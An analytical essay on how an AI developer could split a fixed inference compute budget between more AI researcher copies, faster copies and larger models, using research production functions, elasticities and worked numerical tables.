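# Dividing inference compute between more AI researchers, faster ones and larger models

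## Copies, speed and model size: three uses of one compute budget

Inference compute is the computing power used to run an AI model after training. A developer whose models can do research has three main ways to use a fixed amount of it: run more AI researchers at once, run each one faster, or run fewer copies of a larger, more capable model. AI companies already report that their models speed up internal research (Tadepalli, 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*), so this is a practical choice. The choice is difficult because the three options can use the same amount of compute but produce quite different amounts of research.

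A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using the text so far to produce each new token. During inference, each new token therefore usually needs its own pass through the model. During training, the model can process all the tokens of a text in parallel, as an article in ACM Queue explains. So people who train a model care only about total tokens per second, while people who run one also have to care about how long each token takes, according to the online guide *All About Transformer Inference*.

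A model that produces 50 tokens a second needs about five and a half hours to complete a line of reasoning a million tokens long. Running a second copy does not shorten the wait, because each token depends on the ones before it, but the second copy can work on something else in the meantime.

### The same budget, spent three ways

A copy is one running instance of an AI researcher, and n is the number of copies running at once. What each copy costs depends on the size of the model. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, counts about two arithmetic operations per token for every parameter, the parameters being the numbers that a model learned in training. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 200 billion operations per token, or 10 trillion a second if it writes 50 tokens a second. A developer with 1,000 trillion operations a second to spend could run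 100 such copies. (These are round numbers for illustration, and they leave out the time that chips spend fetching data from memory.)

The same developer could run 50 copies at 100 tokens a second, or 25 copies of a 400-billion-parameter model at the original 50 tokens a second. It could also increase both speed and model size, since ten copies of a 500-billion-parameter model at 100 tokens a second use the same budget.

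It helps to write this down once. Let C be the inference compute budget, counted in reference copies, so that C = 100 in the example. Let s be serial speed, meaning how fast one copy thinks relative to the reference speed, and let m be model size, meaning the parameters that the model uses for each token relative to the reference model. Then

n × s^κ × m = C

The speed-cost exponent κ is the percentage rise in the compute a copy needs when its speed rises by one percent. If κ = 1, a copy at double speed needs double the compute, because it writes twice as many tokens with the same compute per token. If κ is above 1, each token takes more compute at higher speeds. At κ = 1.5, a copy that runs four times as fast needs eight times the compute, and the budget covers about 12 copies instead of the 25 it would cover at κ = 1.

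There is good reason to worry that κ is above 1, because making a single copy faster requires spreading the model over more chips, which then lose time passing results to one another. In Erdil's model, adding chips beyond a certain number even makes the copy slower. Computation per token rises roughly in proportion to model size.

Writers on AI progress often count only the number of copies. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) assume for their baseline that all the growth in inference compute goes into a larger population of AI researchers. They add that this probably understates the growth in research effort, because a developer could also use the compute to give each researcher more serial reasoning time, and could use better training to produce fewer but smarter models. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* lists the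 same three options for using better algorithms. One reason it gives for not putting everything into intelligence is that some work benefits from more researchers but gains little from smarter ones.

### Why total thinking does not settle the matter

The obvious way to compare combinations of copies and speed is to multiply the two. A hundred copies at reference speed, ten copies at ten times the speed and one copy at a hundred times the speed all do a hundred researcher-days of thinking per day. If κ = 1, they also use the same amount of compute, so on this measure the developer has no reason to prefer one over the others.

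One hundred researchers working for one day can check 100 unrelated pieces of code, and so can one researcher working for 100 days. But if the job is a proof in which each of 30 steps uses the result of the previous one, the group of 100 will struggle, because 99 of them have nothing useful to do until someone finishes the first step. All 100 may well attempt that step at once and produce the same answer.

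The lone researcher can always imitate the group by doing each member's day of work in turn, but not the reverse, because the lone researcher's work on day 60 builds on the results of day 59. A group of people does have the advantage of varied backgrounds, but copies of one model have much less of this variety. A copy that runs 100 times as fast fits the lone researcher's 100 days into one. Redwood Research similarly describes fast AI researchers as a workforce that can merge 50 people "into 1 person who thinks 50x faster".

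In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an AI company with the same total compute as today's companies but fewer researchers and much less working time. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less algorithmic progress should also expect a lab full of automated researchers to make much more. This is a reasonable appeal to intuition, but it doesn't help in choosing between copies and speed, because the imaginary company has less of both.

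This means that n × s, the number of copies times their speed, is the wrong quantity to maximize. But speed isn't necessarily the best use of the compute, because a fast researcher still has to wait for slow experiments, and generating tokens faster may take more compute per token.

### The research production function

Growth economists have a standard equation for how research effort turns into progress, which goes back to work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995. In Tadepalli's notation it is

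dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. For AI, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute that a developer needs to reach a given capability. The paper estimates that A rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026 by one simple measure, the cost of matching the 2019 model GPT-2. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A is improving at a given moment, which is called "research output" below. R is effective research labor, the combined contribution of everyone doing the research. The constant δ only converts units.

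The exponent λ, which ranges from 0 to 1, reflects duplicated effort, or what economists call "stepping on toes". Doubling research labor doubles progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.41 if λ = 0.5, because researchers working in parallel partly repeat one another's work.

The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances, an effect called "fishing out". Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δ R^λ A^(−β). If β = 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth rate that a given research effort can sustain. If λ = 0.5 as well, a lab would need four times the research labor to get back to the old growth rate.

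β doesn't affect the best way to divide today's budget. A and δ are the same whether the developer runs 100 slow copies or ten fast ones, so the best division is the one with the largest R. How hard ideas are to find affects how far the progress goes, but it gives no reason to prefer copies over speed.

The standard equation uses a single number, R, to represent how many researchers there are, how fast they think and how good they are. A hundred researchers and one researcher at 100 times the speed therefore have the same R and get the same penalty from λ, even though the penalty is for duplicated work and a person working alone has nobody to duplicate. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish the two cases in a footnote. Using a λ of 0.75, which they take from the growth literature, they estimate that 100 times the research effort within one year is worth only about as much as a 30-fold speed-up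 of the research (100^0.75 is about 32).

Tadepalli objects to lumping quality together with quantity. He points out that the equation, taken literally, implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that it can't, so extra copies don't help with the tasks that AI can't do.

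A more modest repair keeps the power-function form and gives each use its own exponent. Research output is then proportional to

n^λ × s^φ × m^γ

Here λ belongs to the number of copies alone and keeps its name, the parallelization exponent. The speed exponent φ does the same job for serial speed. Writers often take it to be 1, on the grounds that if every step of thinking takes half as long, and nothing else holds up the work, the whole project takes half as long. The size exponent γ covers model size and works through the capability that size brings. In the running example a model four times as large leaves room for only 25 copies. With λ = 0.5 that cut in numbers halves research output, so the larger model has to be good enough to double it again before the developer even breaks even. (Letters vary in this literature. Cunningham and colleagues use γ for returns to capability, however the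 capability came about, and other authors use φ for the difficulty of finding ideas.)

Tadepalli's objection still applies to this form, because enough copies of a weak model can always make up for a strong one. The separate exponents only increase the number of copies needed. If the weak model produces a tenth of the strong one's output at equal numbers, λ = 0.5 means that matching it takes 100 times as many copies. Assuming that more copies can always compensate seems tolerable when a developer is comparing models of similar ability, but much less so when the weaker model cannot do the work at all. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that nobody really knows the shape of the function, since it depends on "the returns to intelligence".

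### Elasticities, corners and interior optima

All four exponents are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one percent and everything else stays the same. If λ = 0.5, one percent more copies gives about half a percent more research. In a power function, the elasticity equals the exponent, so it is the same at every scale.

Constant exponents are convenient, but real elasticities may change. Assuming they are constant is riskier the further the inputs are from the range where anyone has measured them. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a version in which AI researchers take on the easily shared tasks early, so each further researcher finds less to do and progress rises only with the logarithm of their number. The elasticity would then be one divided by the natural logarithm of the number of researchers, or about 0.22 at 100 researchers and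 0.11 at 10,000.

The exponents determine what kind of answer the budget problem has. With λ = 0.5, φ = 1, κ = 1 and the model held fixed, the table gives research output for five ways of dividing a budget of 100 in two cases. In the first, researchers only think. In the second, a ten-hour research cycle consists of eight hours of thinking at reference speed and two hours of waiting for an experiment. Faster thinking shortens only the eight hours.

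| Copies | Speed | Total thinking | Output, no waiting | Output, with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 14.1 | 11.8 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 20.0 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 31.6 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100.0 | 4.8 |

Without waiting, output keeps rising as the developer trades copies for speed, and the best choice is a single copy at 100 times the reference speed. This is a corner solution: one use goes to its limit and the others stay at their minimum. (Whether any hardware could run a copy that fast is another matter.)

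With waiting, the best choice is 25 copies at four times the speed. Each copy then finishes a cycle in four hours, two of thinking and two of waiting. This is an interior optimum, meaning that the developer divides the budget and a small shift toward either more speed or more copies lowers output. Although total thinking is 100 in every row, output in the last column varies by a factor of 2.6.

### Where the budget comes from

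An AI developer has to pay for three kinds of compute. Training compute makes the model. Experiment compute runs the tests that researchers design, which are often smaller training runs that show whether an idea works. Inference compute, when used for research, runs the AI researchers.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) have AI companies choose all three, along with the number of human staff. In their model, the number of AI researchers equals the inference compute, scaled up for better algorithms, divided by the compute that one copy needs. They take the compute per copy as given. Dividing the budget between copies, speed and size means treating that amount as a choice, since a developer can change how much compute a copy needs by changing its speed or the size of its model. This problem takes C as already set, so it leaves aside whether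 some of the money would have done more good if spent on experiments. Tadepalli, whose model also covers only inference compute, leaves the allocation between the different kinds of compute to future research.

Outsiders do not know how large C is in practice. Cunningham and colleagues looked for data on the share of research spending that goes to inference and found none. Even the better-documented shares are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%, whereas Whitfill and Wu rely on a press report that OpenAI's spending on research compute that year was a third of its spending on training. The two figures presumably rest on different definitions of research and training.

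A developer can run more copies or faster ones on the chips it has, but it can run a larger model only if it has already trained one, and that training drew on a separate compute budget. Choosing m is best understood as choosing among models that are already trained, so the only extra compute to count for a larger model is what it uses for each token.

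## Constant exponents: why one use takes the whole budget

The simplest version of the budget problem gives each use a single exponent that never changes. The developer picks the number of copies n, the serial speed s and the model size m so as to make effective research labor

R = n^λ × s^φ × m^γ

as large as possible, while keeping to the budget

n × s^κ × m = C

R already includes the penalty for duplicated work, so research output is proportional to R. For now, n, s and m must each be at least 1, which means there is at least one copy, running at the reference speed or faster, on the reference model or a larger one.

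In this problem, diminishing returns aren't a good reason to spread the budget around, though they normally are. Many people would probably want to spread it because, if λ is 0.5, the hundredth copy adds much less than the first.

### The problem in logarithms

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

ln R = λ ln n + φ ln s + γ ln m

ln C = ln n + κ ln s + ln m

Both equations are now linear. One more unit of ln n (copies) uses one unit of ln C and adds λ to ln R. One more unit of ln s (speed) uses κ units of ln C and adds φ to ln R, so speed adds φ/κ per unit of ln C. One more unit of log model size uses one unit of ln C and adds γ to ln R.

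Now let a, b and c be the shares of ln C that go to copies, speed and size, so that a + b + c = 1. Then

ln R = ln C × (a λ + b φ/κ + c γ)

The bracket is a weighted average of λ, φ/κ and γ, and a weighted average can't be larger than the largest number in it. The best the developer can do is to put all the weight on that number, which gives R = C raised to the power of the largest return. If two uses tie for the highest return, a mixture of them does equally well, but it never does better. (The shares are shares of a logarithm. Eight copies at four times the speed split a budget of 64 evenly when κ = 1.5, because 8 × 4^1.5 = 8 × 8.)

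Diminishing returns don't stop one use from taking the whole budget, because the compute requirements multiply. By contrast, the hours a researcher spends on different kinds of work add up, so diminishing returns favor splitting them. To estimate how much AI speeds up researchers, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, uses Cobb-Douglas, the most common production function in economics. Research output is the quantity of code raised to the power β times the quantity of everything else raised to the power 1 − β. Suppose β = 0.5 and a researcher has ten hours, each producing one unit of either kind of work. Five hours on each gives an output of 5, nine hours on one and one hour on the other gives 3, and ten hours of pure coding gives nothing.

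That function has the same form as R, yet the even split is easily the best. Hours start at zero, so a researcher who neglects one kind of work makes the whole product zero. A developer who puts no extra compute into speed still has s = 1, and multiplying by 1 doesn't reduce the product.

The same difference limits a rule from Cunningham and colleagues. They show that the share of its budget a cost-minimizing developer spends on each research input equals the elasticity of R with respect to that input, once R is scaled to have constant returns. The rule works for staff, experiments and inference, which a developer buys separately at given prices. It doesn't apply to copies, speed and size, because the price of a copy depends on how fast it runs and how large its model is.

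### A budget of 64

Take C = 64, φ = 1, κ = 1.5 and γ = 0.6, and try two values of λ.

| Division of the budget | n | s | m | R if λ = 0.5 | R if λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All copies | 64 | 1 | 1 | 8.0 | 22.6 |
| All size | 1 | 1 | 64 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| All speed | 1 | 16 | 1 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Copies and speed | 8 | 4 | 1 | 11.3 | 19.0 |
| All three evenly | 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 11.6 | 16.4 |

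With λ = 0.5, the returns are 0.5 for copies, about 0.67 for speed and 0.6 for size, so the whole budget should go to speed. With λ = 0.75, it should all go to copies. Both mixtures do worse than the best single use in both columns. The mixture of copies and speed always gives the geometric mean of the results from putting everything into copies and everything into speed. For example, 11.3 is the square root of 8 × 16.

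Each doubling of speed cuts the number of copies by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. When λ = 0.5, losing those copies divides research output by 1.68 while the extra speed doubles it, for a net gain of 19%. Every further doubling also gains 19%, so the developer should keep trading copies for speed until only one copy is left. When λ = 0.75, each doubling of speed reduces output by about 8%, so the developer should not trade any copies for speed.

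### Where the winner changes

Copies beat speed when λ is greater than φ/κ, and speed wins when λ is smaller. The table below gives the winner for several values of the exponents, with φ fixed at 1. The numbers in brackets are R at C = 64.

| κ | Return to speed, φ/κ | γ | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 | speed (64) | speed (64) | speed (64) |
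| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.3 or 0.6 | speed (16) | speed (16) | copies (23) |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.9 | size (42) | size (42) | size (42) |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.3 | speed (8) | copies or speed (8) | copies (23) |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.6 | size (12) | size (12) | copies (23) |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.9 | size (42) | size (42) | size (42) |

If fast tokens cost no more than slow ones (κ = 1), the whole budget should go to speed for any λ and γ below 1. So copies should get the budget only if speed is expensive or φ is well below 1, perhaps because faster researchers have to wait for experiments.

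With λ = 0.5 and φ = 1, making copies faster is a better use of compute than adding copies until κ reaches 2, at which point doubling a copy's speed quadruples its compute. With the λ of 0.75 used in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, adding copies is better once κ passes 1.33. The value of κ on real hardware therefore matters about as much as the value of λ, although writers on AI progress argue much more about λ.

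Near the switching point, the choice matters less than the table suggests. If λ = 0.65, φ/κ = 0.67 and C = 64, the best choice is to spend the whole budget on speed. A developer who buys only copies gets an output of 14.9 instead of 16, a loss of about 7%. But the ratio between the outputs at two corners is C raised to the difference in their returns, so the same mistake loses a larger share of output as the budget grows. With a budget of a million reference copies, the loss is 21%. Choosing a use whose return is 0.1 below the best loses about a third of the output at C = 64 and three quarters at a million.

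### What a corner means in practice

With C equal to a million and κ = 1.5, spending the whole budget on speed would mean running one copy 10,000 times as fast as the reference, which nobody expects an AI company to do. A copy has a top speed, as Erdil's hardware model already implies, and the developer can't use a model larger than the largest it has trained.

Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, uses "feasible set" to mean the combinations that a developer can run. A hardware memory limit can exclude a large model even if its arithmetic seems to need little compute, and a deadline can exclude a long serial search.

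When uses have ceilings, the developer does best by funding the use with the highest return up to its limit, then the next best use up to its own limit, and so on until the budget runs out. Any other division would move budget from a use with a higher return to one with a lower return.

In the example with λ = 0.5, suppose that copies can't run faster than four times the reference speed and that the largest trained model is four times the reference size. The developer raises speed to its limit first, which uses a factor of 8 out of the 64, and then size, which uses a factor of 4. That leaves a factor of 2 for copies, so the developer runs two copies of the largest model at top speed, and R is about 13.0.

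An outside observer could mistake this developer's use of all three options for a belief in balance. If the budget now grows to 256, speed and size can't increase, so all the new compute goes to copies, which rise from 2 to 8 even though they have the lowest return of the three. The baseline in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also puts all growth in inference compute into more researchers. Perhaps the best defense of this is that speed and size may have reached their limits. In that case λ is the right exponent for the extra compute, even though copies would be a poor use of it if faster chips or larger models were available.

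The floors matter too, mostly when extra copies are the best use of compute. At λ = 0.75, doubling speed lowers R by 8%, so halving it raises R by 9%. A developer who can go below the reference speed could run 181 copies at half speed and raise R from 22.6 to 24.7, then halve the speed again. If the formula held at every speed, the best research lab would have an enormous number of extremely slow researchers, which is absurd. Presumably, slowing the copies eventually stops reducing the compute used per token, or makes their answers arrive too late to be useful. Constant exponents capture neither effect, so a model that uses them needs an explicit minimum speed.

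### Only ratios of exponents matter

Research output has no natural unit. We could measure it by the fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, or by the square root of that number. Tadepalli points out that the level of technology in growth models has no natural unit either, so data can identify the elasticities in his model only up to a common scale.

This does no harm to the division of the budget. Take any rescaling that preserves order, so that more research always gets a higher number. The split with the largest R then also has the largest rescaled R. For instance, replacing R with its square root halves every exponent. With λ = 0.5 the returns in the running example fall from 0.5, 0.67 and 0.6 to 0.25, 0.33 and 0.3, and the outputs of the three corners become 2.8, 4.0 and 3.5. Speed still wins, and the best split is the same one. (This assumes that the developer knows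 what each split will produce. If results depend on luck and the developer cares about the average, rescaling can change which gamble looks best.)

To choose between copies and speed, a developer doesn't need to know λ and φ separately, only how many times as many copies would match a doubling of speed. Doubling speed multiplies research by 2^φ, and matching that takes 2^(φ/λ) times as many copies. With λ = 0.5 and φ = 1, that is four times as many. If κ = 1.5, doubling speed takes only 2.8 times the compute, so it uses less compute than adding copies. With λ = 0.75, about 2.5 times as many copies would be enough, and adding them takes less compute than doubling speed. A lab could ask its researchers about this trade-off directly, without defining a unit of research.

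When comparing copies with speed, it is an easy mistake to measure research labor by total thinking, n × s, and raise that to the power λ. In the equations of Tadepalli and of Whitfill and Wu, λ applies to the whole research composite. If that composite is n × s, the return is λ for copies and λ/κ for speed. Both contain the factor λ, so by invariance it doesn't affect the comparison. Every split ties if κ = 1, and copies win for any κ above 1, no matter how much parallel researchers duplicate one another's work.

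A low λ from the growth literature therefore favors speed only if we also assume that the penalty applies to the number of researchers and not to serial thought. Setting φ = 1 while keeping λ below 1 makes that assumption. It is plausible, but it doesn't come from the data growth economists based λ on, and much of the case for speed depends on it.

### Adding experiment compute

Let E be experiment compute, fixed in advance, and let research progress be F(R, E), where F is any function that rises with R. For any E, progress is greatest when R is greatest, so the developer can decide how to divide C without knowing anything else about F.

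The usual choice for F is a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES:

F = [½ R^ρ + ½ E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ), and Cobb-Douglas is the special case σ = 1. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses the example of ρ = −0.4, a value used by the research group Epoch AI, which makes σ about 0.71. At that value, if experiment compute stays fixed, even unlimited research labor makes software progress at most six times as fast as today. Economic estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, according to the same essay, which puts the maximum speedup anywhere from about 2 times to about 100 times.

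We can see the effect on the budget of 64 by setting E = 1 and keeping λ = 0.5. Spending the whole budget on copies, size or speed gave R of 8, 12.1 and 16 respectively. With ρ = −0.4, progress becomes 2.3, 2.6 and 2.8. Speed is still best and copies still worst, but speed is now only 21% better than copies, when before it was twice as good. At ρ = −1.2 its lead is under 4%, and a developer might reasonably decide that the choice isn't worth the trouble.

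σ has a much bigger effect on how much inference compute is worth buying. Doubling C from 64 to 128 and spending it all on speed raises R by 59%. With ρ = −0.4 that turns into only 11% more progress, and some of the money would probably have done more good in experiments.

The division doesn't depend on σ, which is fortunate because σ is so uncertain. Whitfill and Wu try two versions of the experiment input. In one it is research compute. In the other it is the number of experiments that a lab can run near the scale of its frontier models. They calculate this number by dividing research compute by training compute and multiplying by a factor for how well researchers extrapolate from small runs. If researchers can learn as much from runs a thousandth of the size, the factor is 1,000. Tadepalli reads the resulting estimates of σ as ranging from no substitution to easy substitution, and Cunningham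 and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The best way to divide C is the same in both versions, as long as research labor enters F only through R.

That condition is fairly strict. It fails if a fast copy spends much of its time waiting for experiments, because the value of speed then depends on how quickly experiments finish.

It can also fail for model size. Redwood Research observes that the best research scientists at an AI company are much better than the median ones at getting results out of experiment compute. If larger models have this skill, increasing m makes each experiment more valuable as well as adding to R. A shortage of experiments then becomes a reason to spend inference compute on larger models.

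Size can also have an effect outside the composite in Tadepalli's model, which separates tasks that AI can do from tasks it can't. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, even unlimited AI labor raises research capacity to at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times what the human staff could produce alone, where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With his σ of 0.61, this ceiling is about 6 if AI can do half the tasks and about 10 if it can do 60%. Only a model that can do more of the tasks raises the ceiling, and such a model may need to be larger. It is therefore safer to assume separability when choosing between copies and speed than when the choice involves size.

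### How far constant exponents reach

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) gives two justifications for the Cobb-Douglas form, which has constant exponents. The form can emerge from plausible assumptions about individual producers, or it can serve "merely as an atheoretic aggregator function" with reasonable properties. Nobody has supplied such assumptions for AI researchers, so only the second, weaker justification is available.

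The corner result holds even if the exponents vary, as long as the returns to copies, speed and size don't change relative to one another. In the CES example, the elasticity of progress with respect to R falls from 0.5 at R = 1 to about 0.25 at R = 16, but all three returns fall by the same proportion, so their ranking stays the same.

The exponents very likely change. Cunningham and colleagues expect γ, the response of research to capability, to be rising over time, on the grounds that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. This is hard to dispute, since the early models couldn't do research at all. A γ estimated on weak models would therefore be too low for strong ones. The return to copies probably falls as their number grows, as it does when progress rises only with the logarithm of that number.

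An error in λ matters much less over a small range of copies than over a large one. If the true λ is 0.3 and a developer believes it is 0.5, it will expect a doubling of copies to multiply research by 1.41, but the real figure is 1.23. For a 10,000-fold increase in copies, it will expect a factor of 100 and get 16.

Emadi separates a scaling result, which shows how quality responds to one resource with everything else held at one setting, from an allocation claim, that one division of a budget beats another. If exponents were constant, a few scaling results would be enough to support an allocation claim, because the elasticity for copies would be the same at every speed and model size. Without that assumption, a λ measured with slow copies of a small model may be wrong for fast copies of a large one. The scaling results must also measure compute in the same way as the budget being divided.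 A study that counts only arithmetic operations will find κ = 1 automatically, since a fast copy does the same arithmetic per token as a slow one.

A developer can still use the comparison near its current position by replacing the constant exponents with local elasticities. For example, it might run eight copies at four times the reference speed and find that 1% more copies would add 0.5% to research, while 1% more speed would add 1% but require 1.5% more compute. It should then shift some compute toward speed and measure again. If the return to speed falls until it matches the return to copies, the developer should stop there, well before speed takes the whole budget.

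## When a mixture of copies and speed is best

Suppose a developer moves a little compute from copies to speed, measures research output, and repeats. With one percent fewer copies, output falls by λ percent. Each remaining copy can then use one percent more compute, which makes it 1/κ percent faster and raises output by φ/κ percent. The developer should stop when the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens when λ = φ/κ. The same reasoning applies to a larger model, where the gain is γ percent. At an interior optimum, therefore,

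λ = φ/κ = γ

Each use of compute has an output elasticity (λ for copies, φ for speed, γ for size) and a cost elasticity (1 for copies, κ for speed, 1 for size). At an interior optimum, the ratio of output elasticity to cost elasticity is the same for every use. This ratio also measures the return on additional compute. If it is 0.5, one percent more compute produces about half a percent more research, whichever use gets it.

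A mixture can be better than the best single use only if the elasticities change with n, s or m. From here on, λ, φ, κ and γ mean the local values at the developer's current division of compute.

The ratio for each use also has to fall, relative to the others, as the developer spends more on that use. Suppose going faster is expensive at first, perhaps because it needs a different kind of chip, and then becomes cheaper, so that κ falls from 3 to 1.2 as speed rises. With λ = 0.5 and φ = 1, the ratios are equal where κ = 2. If the developer goes slightly faster than that, κ drops below 2 and it gains by going faster still. If it goes slightly slower, it gains by slowing down further. The division where the ratios are equal is therefore worse than any other division near it.

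### When speed grows more expensive

The simplest cause of a mixture is a κ that rises with speed. Setting λ = φ/κ and rearranging gives the best speed as the one where

κ(s) = φ/λ

With φ = 1, the developer should keep speeding up its copies until κ reaches 2.5 when λ is 0.4, 2 when λ is 0.5, and 1.33 when λ is 0.75. If κ is already above the value for its λ at the reference speed, the developer shouldn't speed up its copies at all.

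To turn these values of κ into speeds, we need to know how the compute a copy needs rises with its speed. For real hardware this has to be measured, but a made-up example shows how the best speed depends on λ and φ. Suppose that no copy can run faster than 20 times the reference speed, and that a copy at speed s needs 19s/(20 − s) times the compute of a reference copy. A copy at twice the reference speed then needs 2.1 times the compute, and one at ten times the reference speed needs 19 times. In this example κ(s) = 20/(20 − s), which is close to 1 for slow copies and grows without limit near the top speed. The best speed is 20 × (1 − λ/φ).

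| λ | κ at the best speed | Best speed | Copies with C = 1,000 | Research output | Output if all compute goes to copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 12 | 35 | 50 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 53 | 73 | 32 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 5 | 158 | 223 | 178 |

(Outputs are comparable within a row but not between rows, because each row assumes a different λ.)

The best speed still depends a lot on λ, but a wrong estimate of λ now reduces output less. A developer who believes that λ is 0.75, when it is really 0.5, will run its copies at five times the reference speed instead of ten and lose 13% of its output. With κ constant at 1.5, the same mistake would lead it to put everything into copies instead of speed, and at this budget it would lose about two thirds of its output.

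The formula for the best speed doesn't include the budget C, so a developer with a budget of 10,000 should run its copies at the same speed as a developer with 1,000, but run ten times as many.

### When copies wait for experiments

A researcher who thinks faster still has to wait for results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions that machine-learning researchers often wait days for an experiment to finish. Waiting reduces the return to speed even if κ stays the same.

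Suppose that each research cycle consists of 40 hours of thinking at the reference speed, followed by an experiment that takes 4 hours however fast the copy thinks. At speed s, the cycle takes 40/s + 4 hours. The thinking share q is the fraction of the cycle that the copy spends thinking:

q = (40/s) / (40/s + 4)

If the copy becomes one percent faster, its thinking time falls by one percent and the whole cycle by q percent. It therefore finishes q percent more cycles per month, so the return to speed, φ, equals q. The value of q is 0.91 at the reference speed, 0.5 at ten times that speed and 0.09 at 100 times.

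The best speed depends on what happens to a copy's compute while the copy waits. If the waiting copy keeps its chips, then a copy costs s^κ whether or not it is thinking. The condition λ = φ/κ becomes λ = q/κ, or

q = κλ

With λ = 0.5 and κ = 1.5, the copy should spend 75% of its cycle thinking. Since the experiment takes 4 hours, the thinking should take 12, and the best speed is 40/12, or about 3.3. (The example in the introduction, with eight hours of thinking and two of waiting, follows the same rule. There κ was 1, so q should be 0.5, which gives the speed of four in that table.)

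Now suppose that the developer gives the chips to another copy during the wait. Let n count all the copies with a project under way, including paused ones, and let λ apply to that number. A copy uses its chips for only a fraction q of the time, so its average cost is q × s^κ. When speed rises by one percent, thinking time falls by one percent and the cycle by q percent, so q itself falls by 1 − q percent. The cost elasticity of speed is therefore κ − (1 − q), which is lower than κ. The condition for an interior optimum becomes

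λ = q / (κ − 1 + q)

and solving for q gives

q = λ(κ − 1) / (1 − λ)

With the same numbers, q is 0.5. Thinking should take four hours, as long as the experiment, so the best speed is ten. The table shows research output for a budget of 100, as a multiple of one reference copy's output.

| Speed | Hours per cycle | Output if waiting copies keep their compute | Output if they release it |
|---|---|---|---|
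| 1 | 44 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 24 | 10.9 | 11.9 |
| 3.3 | 16 | 11.1 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 12 | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 8 | 9.8 | 13.8 |
| 20 | 6 | 7.8 | 13.4 |

When κλ is below 1, releasing compute multiplies the best speed by κ/(κ − 1), which is 3 at κ = 1.5 and 5 at κ = 1.25. Whether a developer should speed up copies at all can depend on whether it releases compute. With λ = 0.75 and κ = 1.25, a developer whose copies keep their chips should leave the copies at the reference speed, but one that reuses the chips should run its copies about 3.3 times as fast.

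If κ = 1 and copies release their compute, a mixture is no longer best. The formula gives q = 0, which no finite speed can reach. A cycle then uses the same amount of compute at every speed, because a copy that thinks twice as fast needs twice the chips for half as long. Higher speed still shortens the cycle, so the developer should make its copies as fast as the chips allow.

This corner solution is less extreme than the ones with constant exponents. With C = 100 and λ = 0.5, raising speed from 10 to 100 increases output by 35%, and infinite speed would add only about another 5%. At a speed of 100, the developer still has about 11 projects under way, with one copy thinking at any given moment and the other ten projects waiting for results.

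The assumption that copies release their compute while they wait seems realistic for language models, which can stop after any token and continue later. *Agent level parallelism*, an essay mainly about emulated human minds, argues that waiting will slow research less than one might expect. If an experiment runs on a computer, the developer may be able to shut down the waiting researcher and run the experiment on the same hardware. The developer could also switch between agents and always run the one whose next thoughts would be most useful. Switching presumably uses some resources, since the system has to keep or rebuild a paused copy's working memory, so the best speed for this example probably lies between 3.3 and 10.

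The essay also points out that a researcher can refine a theory or plan the next experiment while waiting for results, and that many interesting experiments are short. Both points support higher speeds. The best speed is proportional to the ratio of thinking time to experiment time, so cutting the experiment from four hours to two doubles the best speed. If copies have to queue for experiment compute and results take eight hours instead of four, the best speeds halve, to about 1.7 and 5.

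Faster copies each ask for experiments more often, but the same budget covers fewer of them, so the queue does not get worse. A hundred copies at the reference speed run 100 experiments in 44 hours. The same budget covers 16 copies at 3.3 times the speed, which run about 45 experiments in that time. They still produce 11% more research, because researchers working in parallel are assumed to repeat much of one another's work (λ = 0.5).

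### A ceiling on parallel work

If λ is constant, enough researchers can produce any rate of progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this implausible and gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many of today's engineers join the team, productivity won't double in the next ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, make the changes and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once, but without one, extra engineers can't remove the steps that have to happen in sequence.

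Trammell therefore adds an input missing from growth models, which he calls parallelization technology. It covers whatever lets researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. One of his examples is Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on one project. The research effort that counts is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current parallelization technology can use. He develops the theory in a companion paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*.

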